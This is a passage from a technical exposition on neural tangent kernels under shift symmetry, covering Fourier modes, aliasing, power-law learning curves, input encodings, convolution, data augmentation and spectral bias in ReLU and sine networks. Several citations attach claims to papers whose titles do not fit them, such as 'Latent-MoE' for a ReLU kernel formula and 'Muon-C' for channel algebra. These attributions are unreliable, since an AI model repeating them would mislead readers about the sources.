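Freezing the kernel makes the rates constant. If the kernel changed but stayed shift-symmetric at every moment, the Fourier waves would still be the modes, and each amplitude would shrink by the factor e raised to minus its accumulated rate, but this decay would no longer be exponential in time. The frequencies would also generally not be independent, because the kernel's changes depend on the whole residual, so the rate of one frequency could depend on the progress of another.

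### Four points on a cycle

Take four evenly spaced inputs on a circle again, this time with a kernel of 1 between an input and itself, 0.5 between neighbours and 0.2 between opposite points. The kernel matrix is

| | x_0 | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| x_1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| x_2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x_3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row of the kernel matrix is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are sampled Fourier modes. Its eigenvalues are the discrete Fourier transform of one row. *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (2020) uses this fact to compute convergence rates for networks on evenly spaced inputs. For an N × N matrix, the fast Fourier transform computes the eigenvalues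 in time proportional to N log N instead of N³.

Since the loss averages over the four inputs, each rate is the transformed value divided by 4:

- constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1): (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5)/4 = 0.55
- one cycle, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1): (1 − 0.2)/4 = 0.2
- alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1): (1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5)/4 = 0.05

Suppose the network starts with an error of 1 at x_0 and is right everywhere else. This residual is a quarter of the constant pattern, half of (1, 0, −1, 0) and a quarter of the alternating pattern:

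(1, 0, 0, 0) = ¼(1, 1, 1, 1) + ½(1, 0, −1, 0) + ¼(1, −1, 1, −1)

The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) is absent and stays absent. Multiplying each of the three parts by its own exponential gives the residual at any time:

| Time | x_0 | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.645 | −0.143 | −0.026 | −0.143 |
| 10 | 0.220 | −0.151 | 0.085 | −0.151 |
| 20 | 0.101 | −0.092 | 0.083 | −0.092 |
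| 40 | 0.034 | −0.034 | 0.034 | −0.034 |

The alternating pattern accounts for a quarter of the squared error at the start, 91% at time 10, and almost all of what remains by time 40. As in the two-input example, correcting one output makes others worse. The error at x_1 and x_3 reaches −0.18 around time 4.8 before it begins to shrink. The error at x_2 is negative at first and later positive.

### Discrete steps

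Gradient descent on the linearised network replaces the residual r by r − ηTr at each step. Step size doesn't enter the proof that T has Fourier modes, so the modes remain exactly independent. After n steps, the amplitude of mode k is

c_k(n) = (1 − ηλ_k)^n c_k(0)

For squared loss and a linearised model, the nonzero curvatures of the loss are equal to the rates. The stability limit for curvature therefore applies to every mode, and η must be below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest rate. In the four-point example the limit is 2/0.55, or about 3.64:

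| Mode | Factor per step, η = 1 | η = 3 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, rate 0.55 | 0.45 | −0.65 | −1.2 |
| One cycle, rate 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Alternating, rate 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.8 |

At η = 3 the constant mode changes sign at every step but still shrinks. At η = 4 it grows by 20% a step, while the two slower patterns keep converging. A real network would soon leave the region where the linearisation holds.

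The fastest mode thus limits how quickly the slow ones can learn. Even at the largest stable step size η, the error in a mode with a small rate λ takes roughly λ_max/(2λ) steps to shrink by a factor of e. If λ is a thousandth of λ_max, that is about 500 steps.

*Generalization error of spectral algorithms* (Velikanov, Panov and Yarotsky, 2024) generalises this by describing a training method by h(λ), the fraction of a mode with rate λ that it has fitted so far. Gradient flow has h(λ) = 1 − e^(−λt), and n steps of gradient descent with step size η give h(λ) = 1 − (1 − ηλ)^n. For any first-order method, which builds its steps from fixed combinations of past gradients, h after n steps is a polynomial of degree n with h(0) = 0. Gradient descent with momentum is one such method. It can fit the slow modes faster, but it doesn't mix them with the others, and it can't fit a mode whose rate is zero.

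### Evenly spaced samples of a circle

A real training set has finitely many inputs, so it can't be uniform over the whole circle. But if the N inputs are evenly spaced, they form their own domain, which is closed under shifts by one place. The proof applies exactly to this domain. The modes on the training inputs are waves sampled at N points, and only their rates differ from the full-circle case.

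They change because N points can't distinguish all frequencies. With eight evenly spaced inputs, cos x, cos 7x and cos 9x take the same value at every one of them. In general, frequencies that differ by a multiple of N coincide on the training inputs, a phenomenon known as aliasing. To find its effect, write the kernel as the sum of λ_m e^(im(x−x')) over all frequencies m, where λ_m is the rate for uniform inputs on the full circle, and apply the operator for the N samples to e_k. The average of e^(i(k−m)x') over the samples is 1 if m differs from k by a multiple of N and 0 otherwise (taking one sample at angle 0), so

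(T e_k)(x) = Σ_n λ_(k+nN) e^(i(k+nN)x)

On the training inputs, all the waves in this sum are equal to e_k. The rate is therefore the sum of their coefficients:

λ̂_k = Σ_n λ_(k+nN), with n running over all whole numbers

Velikanov and colleagues derive this formula. *Spectral Landmarks* (Schreiber, 2026), which is about choosing a few representative points for a kernel, proves it. Schreiber's version is multiplied by the number of points because it doesn't average over them.

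Suppose the full-circle rate of frequency k is one half to the power |k|, and there are eight samples. Frequency 1 then has the rate 0.510 instead of 0.5, since its nearest aliases, −7 and 9, contribute very little. Frequency 4 has the rate 0.125 instead of 0.0625, because it coincides with −4 and their equal rates add. Aliasing has little effect on waves much longer than the sample spacing, provided the rates fall quickly enough with frequency. Its effect is largest near the highest frequency the samples can represent.

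Between the training inputs, the waves in the sum are no longer equal, and the network learns the whole mixture. If the output starts at zero and the target is cos x, training on the eight samples ends with approximately

0.981 cos x + 0.015 cos 7x + 0.004 cos 9x

which fits every sample but is slightly wrong elsewhere. Each wave in the mixture gets a share proportional to its full-circle rate. The errors at frequencies 1, 7 and 9 therefore do not develop independently as functions on the whole circle, because the samples tie them together. Groups of aliased frequencies remain independent of each other, and Velikanov and colleagues use this to write the expected error on new inputs exactly, as a sum of N terms with no cross terms between groups.

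Aliasing explains a result that Basri and colleagues obtained with the bias-free network. They fitted its output weights to 51 samples of cos 3x, a function the network cannot represent. It matched all 51 points but swung wildly between them. If the samples are evenly spaced, frequency 3 coincides on them with frequency 48 = 51 − 3, which is even, so the network can produce it. The network then learns the sampled pattern at a tiny but positive rate, as a high-frequency wave that passes through the same points. With 52 evenly spaced samples, every alias of 3 would be odd, and the rate would be exactly zero.

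### Several outputs

A network with C outputs has a residual for each of them, and a training step on one output can change another. The kernel K(x, x') becomes a C × C matrix whose entries say how strongly a step on output b at x' changes output a at x. If rotating both inputs leaves this matrix unchanged, the commutation argument works as before, except that a shift acts on the position and leaves the list of outputs alone. *Muon-C* carries out this algebra for the channels of a convolutional layer. Take an error in which every output follows the same wave e_k, with amplitudes collected in a vector v. Then

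T(e_k v) = e_k Λ_k v

where Λ_k is a C × C matrix, the kth Fourier coefficient of the matrix-valued kernel. The amplitudes at frequency k obey dv/dt = −Λ_k v. Frequencies remain independent, but outputs at the same frequency may affect each other.

For two outputs, let Λ_k have 0.3 on the diagonal and 0.1 off it. The sum of the two errors decays at the rate 0.4 and their difference at 0.2. If output 1 starts with an error of amplitude 1 and output 2 starts with none, the error in output 2 grows to an amplitude of 0.125 at time 3.5 before shrinking. Diagonalising each Λ_k separates these combinations, so the full solution is again a set of exponentials, with C rates for each frequency. With 1,000 evenly spaced inputs and ten outputs, the symmetry reduces one 10,000 × 10,000 matrix to 1,000 matrices of size 10 × 10.

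Jacot and colleagues showed that, in the infinite-width limit, the outputs of a fully connected network do not affect each other and all have the same kernel. Each small matrix Λ_k is therefore a single number times the identity matrix in this limit.

The same reduction helps when only part of the input has the symmetry. If an input consists of an angle and another quantity, such as brightness, and rotating the angle leaves the kernel and the data unchanged, then each frequency of the angle has a separate problem in the other quantity. The modes of that problem still have to be computed.

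### How exponentials can add up to a power law

Each mode decays exponentially, but the loss need not. It is a sum of exponentials, and if there are many modes with widely spread rates, it can follow a power law over a long stretch of training, falling in proportion to t^(−s) for some exponent s. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021), in *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, derive the exponent from two assumptions. Number the modes from fastest to slowest. The rates fall as a power of the mode number,

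λ_n ≈ B n^(−b)

and so does the squared amplitude that remains in mode n and all slower ones at the start of training:

c_n² + c_(n+1)² + … ≈ A n^(−a)

A rough argument gives the loss's decay exponent as a/b. In the loss, mode n carries the factor e^(−2λ_n t), so by time t training has mostly removed the modes for which 2λ_n t is above 1 and has hardly touched the rest. The boundary is at mode number n = (2Bt)^(1/b). The remaining loss is half the squared amplitude beyond this boundary, which is (A/2)(2Bt)^(−a/b).

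For the exact constant, replace the sum over modes by an integral. The squared amplitude per unit of mode number is aA n^(−a−1), and so

L(t) ≈ ½ ∫ e^(−2Bt n^(−b)) aA n^(−a−1) dn

Changing the variable from n to u = 2Bt n^(−b) moves all the dependence on time outside the integral. The integral that is left over u defines the gamma function Γ, and the result is

L(t) ≈ (A/2) · Γ(a/b + 1) · (2Bt)^(−a/b)

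For example, the Fourier amplitudes of a square wave on a circle fall as 1/k, so the total squared amplitude beyond frequency k also falls as 1/k, which means a = 1. If the rates fall as 1/k², then b = 2 and the loss falls as t^(−1/2), so each halving of the loss takes four times as long as the last. A smoother target has a larger a, so its loss falls faster with the same kernel. The exponent therefore depends on both the kernel and the target, and a measured loss curve isn't enough to separate their effects.

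This derivation doesn't use shift symmetry. Symmetry makes the rates easier to compute, but the loss follows a power law whenever the rates and amplitudes have the right spread. Velikanov and Yarotsky prove the power law for the rates of wide two-layer ReLU networks whose inputs come from a smooth distribution in d dimensions. The loss exponent is 1/(d + 1) for a target that is 1 inside some region and 0 outside, which agrees with the square wave when d = 1. It is 3/(d + 1) for a target generated by another wide random ReLU network. They trained a network with 3,000 hidden units on 10,000 points from a mixture of eight Gaussians, in two and four dimensions, and the loss curves followed the predicted power laws.

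Discrete steps give the same exponent. *Learning Curves for SGD on Structured Features* (2021) starts from the factor (1 − ηλ)^(2t), where t counts steps. For small ηλ this is nearly e^(−2ηλt), so the same argument applies with ηt in place of t.

With a finite number of modes, the power law eventually ends. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) proves that with M modes it holds up to a time of order M^b, when the slowest mode starts to decay noticeably. For example, with 100 modes that have rates 1/k² and squared amplitudes 1/k², 2λt reaches 1 for the slowest mode at time 5,000, and the loss is by then about a sixth of the power-law value. After that, the loss approaches an exponential decay at twice the slowest rate.

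## Where a network's shift symmetry comes from

If a freshly initialised network has a shift-symmetric kernel, the symmetry has to come from the way we encode the inputs, the distribution of the starting weights or the architecture. Otherwise, the first layer's random weights could easily make the kernel larger around one input than around another. The set of training inputs must also be shift-invariant, which we can arrange by training on every shifted copy.

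### Encodings that turn shifts into rotations

A network whose input is an angle x doesn't have to receive x as a single number. It can receive a vector φ(x), such as the point (cos x, sin x) on the unit circle. Increasing x by a then rotates the vector:

φ(x + a) = R φ(x)

The rotation matrix R depends on a but not on x. A fully connected first layer multiplies the input vector φ by a weight matrix W, and the later layers receive only the product. Since W(Rφ) = (WR)φ, rotating the input has the same effect on the output as replacing W with WR. The gradients with respect to the first-layer weights differ by a rotation between these two cases, but the rotation is the same for both inputs, so the inner product of the two inputs' gradients is the same in both cases.

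Write K(φ, φ'; W) for the kernel of a network with first-layer weights W, and E for the average over random starting weights. If W is independent of the other weights, and W and WR have the same distribution, then

E K(Rφ, Rφ'; W) = E K(φ, φ'; WR)

= E K(φ, φ'; W)

The first line moves the rotation from the inputs to the weights, and the second uses the assumption about the weights' distribution. The expected kernel is therefore shift-symmetric for any width, depth or activation function.

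Independent Gaussian weights of equal variance satisfy the assumption for every rotation. Jin and Wu (2026), in *The Symmetry of Differential Neural Tangent Kernel Under the Orthogonal Group*, prove the infinite-width version for fully connected networks of any depth, with or without biases. They also study networks trained to satisfy differential equations, whose loss contains derivatives of the output. A derivative along one coordinate axis depends on that axis's direction, so its kernel generally changes when both inputs rotate. The kernel stays the same if the derivative's direction rotates too, or if the operator is unchanged by rotation, like the Laplacian (the sum of the second derivatives along all axes).

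For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, give the infinite-width kernel in closed form. For two vectors at an angle Δ between 0 and π, it is

K = |φ| |φ'| · (2(π − Δ) cos Δ + sin Δ)/π

On the unit circle, where both inputs have length 1, the kernel is 2 for identical inputs, 0.32 for inputs a quarter-turn apart and 0 for opposite inputs.

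PyTorch draws starting weights from a uniform distribution by default, as *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) mentions. With two input coordinates, each unit's pair of weights is then a random point in a square. Quarter-turns map the square to itself but smaller rotations do not, so the argument guarantees symmetry only for shifts by quarter-turns. Even with Gaussian weights, the guarantee covers only the average kernel. A single network's kernel is approximately symmetric, with deviations that shrink as the width grows.

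### Fourier features and raw coordinates

*Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* extends the circle encoding to many frequencies at once. Its networks take a position v in an image or a three-dimensional scene and return, for example, the colour there. Before the first layer, a fixed map turns v into m pairs of waves:

a_j cos(2π b_j v) and a_j sin(2π b_j v), for j = 1, …, m

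Shifting v rotates each pair by its own angle, so the whole vector still undergoes a rotation. The inner product of two encoded positions shows the symmetry directly:

φ(v) · φ(v') = Σ_j a_j² cos(2π b_j (v − v'))

All encoded positions have the same length, so the infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the inner product of two encodings, as it does on the unit circle. That inner product depends only on v − v', so the kernel does too.

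If the frequencies b_j are whole numbers, the kernel repeats after one unit of v, so the interval from 0 to 1 can be treated as a circle. Practitioners often draw the b_j at random instead, and the kernel then still depends only on v − v' but no longer repeats. On evenly spaced points, its matrix is constant along each diagonal, but the entries don't wrap around from one edge to the other. The matrix therefore isn't circulant, and sampled waves are not exactly its eigenvectors.

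*Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (2021) computes the kernel of a two-layer model that learns its Fourier features. For inputs on the unit circle, this kernel is also shift-symmetric, so a single curve, plotted from any reference point, describes the whole kernel.

A network that receives its position as a raw number generally lacks this symmetry. Wang and Perdikaris (2026), in *Latent-MoE*, calculate the kernel for one hidden layer of ReLU units with biases:

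K(x, y) = (xy + β²)(π − θ)/π + β|x − y|/(2π)

Here β sets the size of the biases, and θ is the angle between the vectors (x, β) and (y, β). With β = 1 the kernel takes these values:

| Inputs | Distance | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 12.8 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 110.8 |
| 3 and 10 | 7 | 29.9 |

The inputs 3 and 10 affect each other about 33 times as strongly as 0 and 1 do, although they are seven times as far apart. The invariance argument fails because the bias acts as a second input coordinate that always equals β. Shifting x moves the vector (x, β) along a straight line and changes its length, so the shift is not a rotation.

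When the coordinate is time, late training points have an outsized effect on the output at every time. Wang and Perdikaris found that dividing the domain among small subnetworks removed this imbalance only when each subnetwork also received the position relative to the centre of its own region.

### One-hot inputs and the loss of spectral bias

One-hot encoding represents each of N items, such as the whole numbers from 0 to N − 1, as a vector with a 1 in that item's own coordinate and 0 in all the others. A cyclic shift of the items permutes the coordinates. Permutations preserve inner products just as rotations do, so the invariance argument works with a permutation matrix in place of R. The weights don't have to be Gaussian here, because permuting independent, identically distributed weights doesn't change their joint distribution.

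The argument holds for every permutation, though, and not only for the N cyclic shifts. Some permutation takes any pair of different items to any other such pair, so the expected kernel has only two values: A between an item and itself, and B between any two different items. If the training set contains each item once, the rates are

constant mode: (A + (N − 1)B)/N

every other mode: (A − B)/N

All non-constant frequencies therefore learn at the same rate, and there is no spectral bias among them. For the two-layer ReLU kernel above, A = 2 and B = 1/π. With four items, the two encodings give these rates:

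| Mode | Points on a circle | One-hot |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| One cycle | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Alternating | 0.34 | 0.42 |

The one-hot kernel contains no information about the order of the items. If the training set omits some of them, the kernel is B between each omitted item and every training item. Training the frozen-kernel model therefore changes the outputs at all the omitted items by the same amount. The model can't, for example, use the answers for 3 and 5 to estimate the answer for 4.

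Mohamadi and colleagues study addition modulo p, encoding each number in its own one-hot block. Permutations can act on each block independently, so the kernel depends only on which blocks agree between two inputs. They prove that gradient descent on their two-layer network has this symmetry even when the kernel changes, and use the symmetry to explain why kernel methods do badly on the task.

Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, represents whole numbers by their remainders after division by many primes, or by their digits, and places each remainder or digit on its own circle. Cyclic shifts are then symmetries, but arbitrary permutations generally are not. Pozdnyakov proves that even with only this smaller symmetry, kernel methods need more than polynomially many examples to do noticeably better than a trivial guess on the Möbius function, which depends on a number's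 prime factors. The proof doesn't cover other encodings.

### Convolution with wrap-around edges

Since a convolutional layer uses the same filter at every position, shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount. This holds exactly on a finite signal only if the filter wraps around at the edges, with the last position next to the first. Image networks usually pad the edges with zeros instead, and a shift then pushes part of the image out of the frame. Bietti and Mairal avoid edges by defining their signals on an infinite grid.

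Write f_p(s) for the output at position p when the input is the signal s, and S_a s for the signal shifted by a. A network built from wrap-around layers satisfies f_p(S_a s) = f_(p−a)(s) for every setting of its parameters. The derivatives with respect to the parameters satisfy the same equation, so

K_(p,q)(S_a s, S_b s') = K_(p−a, q−b)(s, s')

The equation holds exactly for a single network of any width, without averaging over random weights, and it still holds if the kernel changes during training. The two signals can even shift by different amounts. In *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels*, Misof, Kessel and Gerken (2024) derive layer-by-layer formulas for the infinite-width kernels of such networks and of networks with other symmetries.

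The modes depend on how the network combines its positions into an output. Suppose the training inputs are all the shifted copies of one signal, and the network returns one number for each copy. If the last layer gives every position its own independent random weights, the expected kernel between two copies depends only on the difference between their shifts, so its modes are sine and cosine waves.

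If the network instead averages over all positions (global average pooling), its output is the same for every shifted copy of an input. The kernel then has the same value for any two copies, so only the constant mode has a positive rate, and training cannot make the output depend on the shift.

A network can also take its output from a single position. *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* (2022) derives the kernels for this design and two others. With narrow filters, the output depends on only part of the signal, and the kernel between shifted copies of a signal generally has no shift symmetry. The kernel does have this symmetry when the filters span the whole signal.

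### Training on every shifted copy

Data augmentation adds transformed copies of each input to the training set. If it adds every shifted copy, shifting the whole training set only reorders it, so the shift acts on the list of inputs as a permutation matrix Π. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, show that for a fully connected network with a symmetric kernel, the kernel matrix **K** then satisfies Π**K** = **K**Π. This is the finite version of T commuting with shifts.

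Augmentation usually gives all copies of an input the same label. If the residual is also the same on all copies of a training input s_i, their combined effect on the output at s is the residual times

K̄(s, s_i) = average over a of K(s, S_a s_i)

Training on all the copies is then equivalent to training on the originals with the averaged kernel K̄, which keeps only the zero frequency along each set of copies. Misof and colleagues prove this equivalence for the average prediction of infinitely wide networks under squared loss, up to terms quadratic in the learning rate. They also show that averaging a fully connected network's kernel gives the kernel of a convolutional network of the same depth that ends in pooling. In their experiments on handwritten digits with finite-width networks, the average predictions of augmented and symmetric networks moved closer together as more networks were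 included in the averages.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) shows that the average prediction can be symmetric even at finite width and with a kernel that changes during training. The starting weights must have a symmetric distribution, and the architecture must permit the transformed version of every weight setting it permits. The distribution of the weights then stays symmetric throughout training, even with randomly chosen augmented copies and finite steps. The expected kernel therefore stays symmetric too, even while the network learns features.

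The condition on the architecture can fail. For example, a quarter-turn changes a lopsided convolutional filter into one with a different shape, which the architecture may not permit. If the kernel can change during training, the result also requires a target that respects the symmetry, because a target such as cos x may make the kernel lose its shift symmetry. If the kernel is frozen, any target works.

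### Symmetric kernels, functions and targets

If a network's kernel is shift-symmetric, shifting all the training data shifts the learned function with them and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Mohamadi and colleagues state that kernel regression behaves this way exactly when its kernel has this symmetry. The learned function itself doesn't have to be shift-invariant. The only shift-invariant functions on a circle are constants, and a network with such a kernel can learn any wave that has a positive rate.

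In the infinite-width setting of Gerken and Kessel, if all shifted copies of an input have the same label, the average network output over random starts is invariant from the beginning of training, even at inputs unlike any in the training set. Individual networks are not invariant because each starts from its own random function, with errors at many frequencies, but these starting functions average to zero.

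A symmetric target doesn't guarantee that a network will use the symmetry either. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained three common types of image network on handwritten digits in eight orientations. The training set included every pose of nine digits and all but the upright pose of the tenth. Accuracy on the missing pose was far lower than on ordinary test images, and more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Accuracy improved when the training set contained more closely spaced angles.

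Perin and Deny explain the failure with a formula for infinitely wide networks. Suppose the kernel matrix is circulant, the labels alternate between +1 and −1, and the training set omits one point. After training to convergence from zero output, the size of the error at that point is

ε = (1/λ_alt) / (average of 1/λ over all modes)

where λ_alt is the rate of the alternating mode on the full set of points. An error above 1 means that the prediction has the wrong sign. In the four-point circle example, the rates are 0.66, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.34, which gives an error of 1.39. The network predicts −0.39 where the label is +1.

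The point opposite the missing one has the correct label, and a half-turn leaves the whole pattern unchanged. But the kernel between opposite points is zero, so the prediction comes from the two neighbours, which have the wrong label. The kernel also extends slowly learned patterns poorly to missing points, even when those patterns are perfectly regular.

### Rotations of a sphere and other groups

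The commutation argument works for any group of transformations that leaves the kernel and the training inputs unchanged. On a sphere, Gaussian first-layer weights make the expected kernel symmetric under rotation, so the modes are spherical harmonics. In three dimensions there are 2ℓ + 1 independent harmonics of degree ℓ. Rotations mix them with each other but never with harmonics of another degree, and their span contains no smaller nonzero subspace that is closed under rotation. No two degrees transform in the same way under rotation. An operator that commutes with every rotation must therefore multiply all harmonics of a given degree by the same number, so they share a learning rate.

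If a family occurs more than once, which can happen even with ordinary shifts, symmetry gives blocks instead of single modes. Perin and Deny point out that the kernel matrix is circulant on the rotated copies of one image but generally not on the combined rotated copies of two images. Each frequency then occurs once per image, and a 2 × 2 matrix couples the two errors at that frequency, much as it would for a network with two outputs. Different frequencies remain independent.

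Groups whose members don't commute produce blocks even from a single image. An equilateral triangle has six symmetries, three rotations (counting the one that does nothing) and three reflections. Suppose the training inputs are the six versions of one lopsided picture, so that the residual is a list of six numbers. Symmetry divides these lists into the following parts:

- the constant pattern, which is a mode with its own rate
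- the pattern that is +1 on the rotated versions and −1 on the reflected ones, which is also a mode with its own rate
- two two-dimensional families that transform in the same way, which the kernel operator can mix through a 2 × 2 matrix

The eigenvalues of that 2 × 2 matrix are the remaining rates, each shared by two modes. Its eigenvectors depend on the kernel's values, so unlike for waves on a circle, we must compute the kernel before we can write down all the modes. Perin and Deny extend their error formula to all finite groups, including those whose members don't commute.

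For three-dimensional rotations, Misof and colleagues compute network kernels using spherical harmonics and Wigner matrices, which are the counterparts of waves for functions of an object's orientation. In their tests, the rotation-invariant kernel predicted molecular energies more accurately than a fully connected network's kernel over a range of training-set sizes.

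## Learning rates for each frequency, and how to change them

Shift symmetry makes the Fourier waves the modes of a frozen kernel, but it does not determine their learning rates. Those depend on the kernel's values, which in turn depend on the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights. Most networks learn higher frequencies more slowly, so they fit the broad shape of a target long before the fine detail. Researchers call this spectral bias, or the frequency principle.

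### A ReLU network on the circle

Kalvankar works out every rate for a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, whose inputs are points x = (cos φ, sin φ) on the unit circle:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_i a_i max(0, w_i·x + b_i)

The weights a_i and w_i start as independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The biases b_i start at zero, but training can change them.

In the infinite-width limit, the kernel is a sum of three parts, one for each kind of parameter. The bias part is the simplest. The derivative of the output with respect to b_i is a_i/√m where unit i is active and zero elsewhere, so unit i adds to this part only if it is active at both inputs. At the start, a unit is active on the half of the circle centred on the direction of w_i. If the angle between two inputs is δ, with δ between 0 and π, a random unit is active at both with probability (π − δ)/(2π). This probability is the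 bias part of the kernel. For the input weights the derivative has an extra factor x, which multiplies the same probability by cos δ. The output weights contribute the average product of a unit's outputs at the two inputs, which is (sin δ + (π − δ) cos δ)/(2π). The total is

K(δ) = (1/2π) · [ sin δ + 2(π − δ) cos δ + (π − δ) ]

It falls from 1.5 for identical inputs to 0.41 for inputs a quarter-turn apart and 0 for opposite inputs. Its Fourier coefficients are the rates:

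λ_0 = 1/4 + 3/π²

λ_1 = 1/4 + 1/π²

λ_k = (k² + 3) / (π²(k² − 1)²) for even k from 2

λ_k = 1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3

The table splits each learning rate λ_k into the contributions from each kind of parameter. Its last column gives the time, (ln 100)/λ_k, after which 1% of the error remains.

| Frequency | Output weights | Input weights | Biases | Rate | Time to remove 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
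| 0 | 0.203 | 0.101 | 0.250 | 0.554 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.101 | 0.351 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.0225 | 0.0563 | 0 | 0.0788 | 58 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.0113 | 0.0113 | 410 |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.0077 | 0 | 0.0086 | 540 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 | 1,140 |

The decline is uneven. Frequency 3 takes seven times as long to learn as frequency 2, but frequency 4 takes only 1.3 times as long as frequency 3. At high frequencies both formulas approach 1/(π²k²), so doubling the frequency roughly quadruples the training time.

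λ_k is the sum of the parameters' squared effects on frequency k, so its power of k depends on the shape of the parameter derivatives. The derivative with respect to a bias is a step function that jumps at two points on the circle, and the derivatives with respect to the input weights also jump. The Fourier amplitudes of a jump fall as 1/k, so their squares fall as 1/k². The derivative with respect to an output weight is the unit's own output, which has kinks but no jumps, so its squared amplitudes fall as 1/k⁴. Training the output weights alone would therefore favour low frequencies much more strongly. Frequency 4 would learn 25 times more slowly than frequency 2, instead of 9 times.

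The odd frequencies from 3 up learn only through the biases. Without trainable biases, their rates are zero, the constant mode's rate is 3/π², frequency 1's rate is 1/4, and the even rates from 2 up are unchanged. This agrees with what Basri and colleagues found for networks with no biases. The biases in Kalvankar's network start at zero, so its initial output also contains no odd frequencies from 3 up. The network can still learn them, because the step function that describes a bias's effect consists only of a constant and odd frequencies.

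### How spectral bias acquired a theory

Researchers saw the ordering in experiments before anyone had formulas for the rates. Rahaman and colleagues (2019), whose work Kalvankar reviews, trained deep ReLU networks on sums of sine waves and tracked the Fourier coefficients of the output. The low frequencies appeared first, even when the high ones had larger amplitudes in the target. The frozen-kernel model predicts this, since the fraction of a mode's error left at time t doesn't depend on its initial amplitude.

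Rahaman and colleagues also randomly perturbed the parameters of trained networks and found that the low-frequency part of the output was more robust than the high-frequency part. The frozen-kernel model does not obviously explain this, because in a linearised network, independent random changes of equal variance to all the parameters alter the amplitude at frequency k by an amount proportional to √λ_k, which is largest at low frequencies. The robustness may instead come from how training had changed those networks, or from the size of the perturbations.

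The kernel explanation soon followed. Basri and colleagues, and Bietti and Mairal, worked out the modes for ReLU networks on circles and spheres and how fast each is learned. Cao and colleagues (2020) showed that networks in the kernel regime learn the parts of a target with larger eigenvalues faster. If this is why networks learn low frequencies first, they do so because common kernels give those frequencies large eigenvalues, and a kernel with different eigenvalues would produce a different order.

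Later work has mostly made this account more complete. Bowman and Montúfar extended it from the training inputs to the whole learned function. Earlier calculations for two-layer networks often held the output weights fixed, while Kalvankar's includes training them. In the table, training the output weights as well raises the ratio of the constant mode's rate to frequency 3's rate from 31 to 49. This speeds up the low frequencies and leaves frequency 3 unchanged, so it strengthens the bias toward low frequencies without slowing any mode.

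It is less clear how far the ordering carries over to other architectures. Kalvankar trained networks with one and two hidden layers, and an attention block (the component that lets language models relate different parts of their input), on targets containing frequencies 1 to 4. In all three, frequency 1 disappeared from the error first, within a few hundred steps. After that the order was less strict, and in the attention block frequency 4 eventually overtook the others.

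### Choosing the frequencies of the first layer

Multiplying the whole kernel by ten makes every mode learn ten times as fast per unit of time, but it also divides the largest stable step size by ten, so only the ratios between rates matter for gradient descent. Setting the two inputs equal in the kernel's Fourier series shows that the rates of all the modes, counting sine and cosine separately, add up to a fixed total, K(0). In the circle network this total is 1.5, and the constant mode and frequency 1 account for 84% of it.

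When a network uses Fourier features and only its output weights train, each frequency's learning rate is proportional to the probability density of drawing that frequency for the first layer. Choosing the distribution therefore determines how the total learning rate is divided among frequencies.

Suppose the frequencies come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 cycles per unit length. Frequency 5 learns at 61% of the rate of the lowest frequencies, frequency 10 at 14% and frequency 20 at 0.03%. Doubling the standard deviation raises frequency 20 to 14% of the lowest frequencies' rate, but it halves the density near zero, so the lowest frequencies learn half as fast. With a uniform distribution between −20 and 20, all frequencies in that range learn at the same rate, and frequencies outside it do not learn.

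This calculation leaves out the layers that practitioners usually put on top of the Fourier features, but Molina and colleagues found in experiments that the same principle also holds for networks with several layers.

Equal rates aren't always an improvement, because of aliasing. With a steeply falling spectrum, the network fits a sampled pattern almost entirely with the lowest frequency that matches it, which is usually the right one. If the rates are equal well beyond the highest frequency that the samples can represent (the Nyquist frequency), the network fits the samples just as well but oscillates between them. A sensible distribution is therefore broad enough to cover the target's frequencies but has little density above the Nyquist frequency.

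### Networks made of sine waves

Another way to raise the high-frequency rates is to use the sine as the activation function in every hidden layer. The best-known such network is SIREN, which Sitzmann and colleagues introduced in 2020 for storing images, sounds and other signals as functions of position. The scale of its first-layer weights, ω_0, controls which frequencies the first layer produces, and later layers can add new ones because the sine of a sine wave contains higher harmonics.

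Combette, Venaille and Pustelnik (2025), in *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network*, calculated how the starting weights of the later layers affect the kernel. If these weights are uniform between −c/√N and c/√N, where N is the width, then in a wide, deep network each layer multiplies the variance of the gradients passing through it by

(c²/6) · (1 + e^(−2s²))

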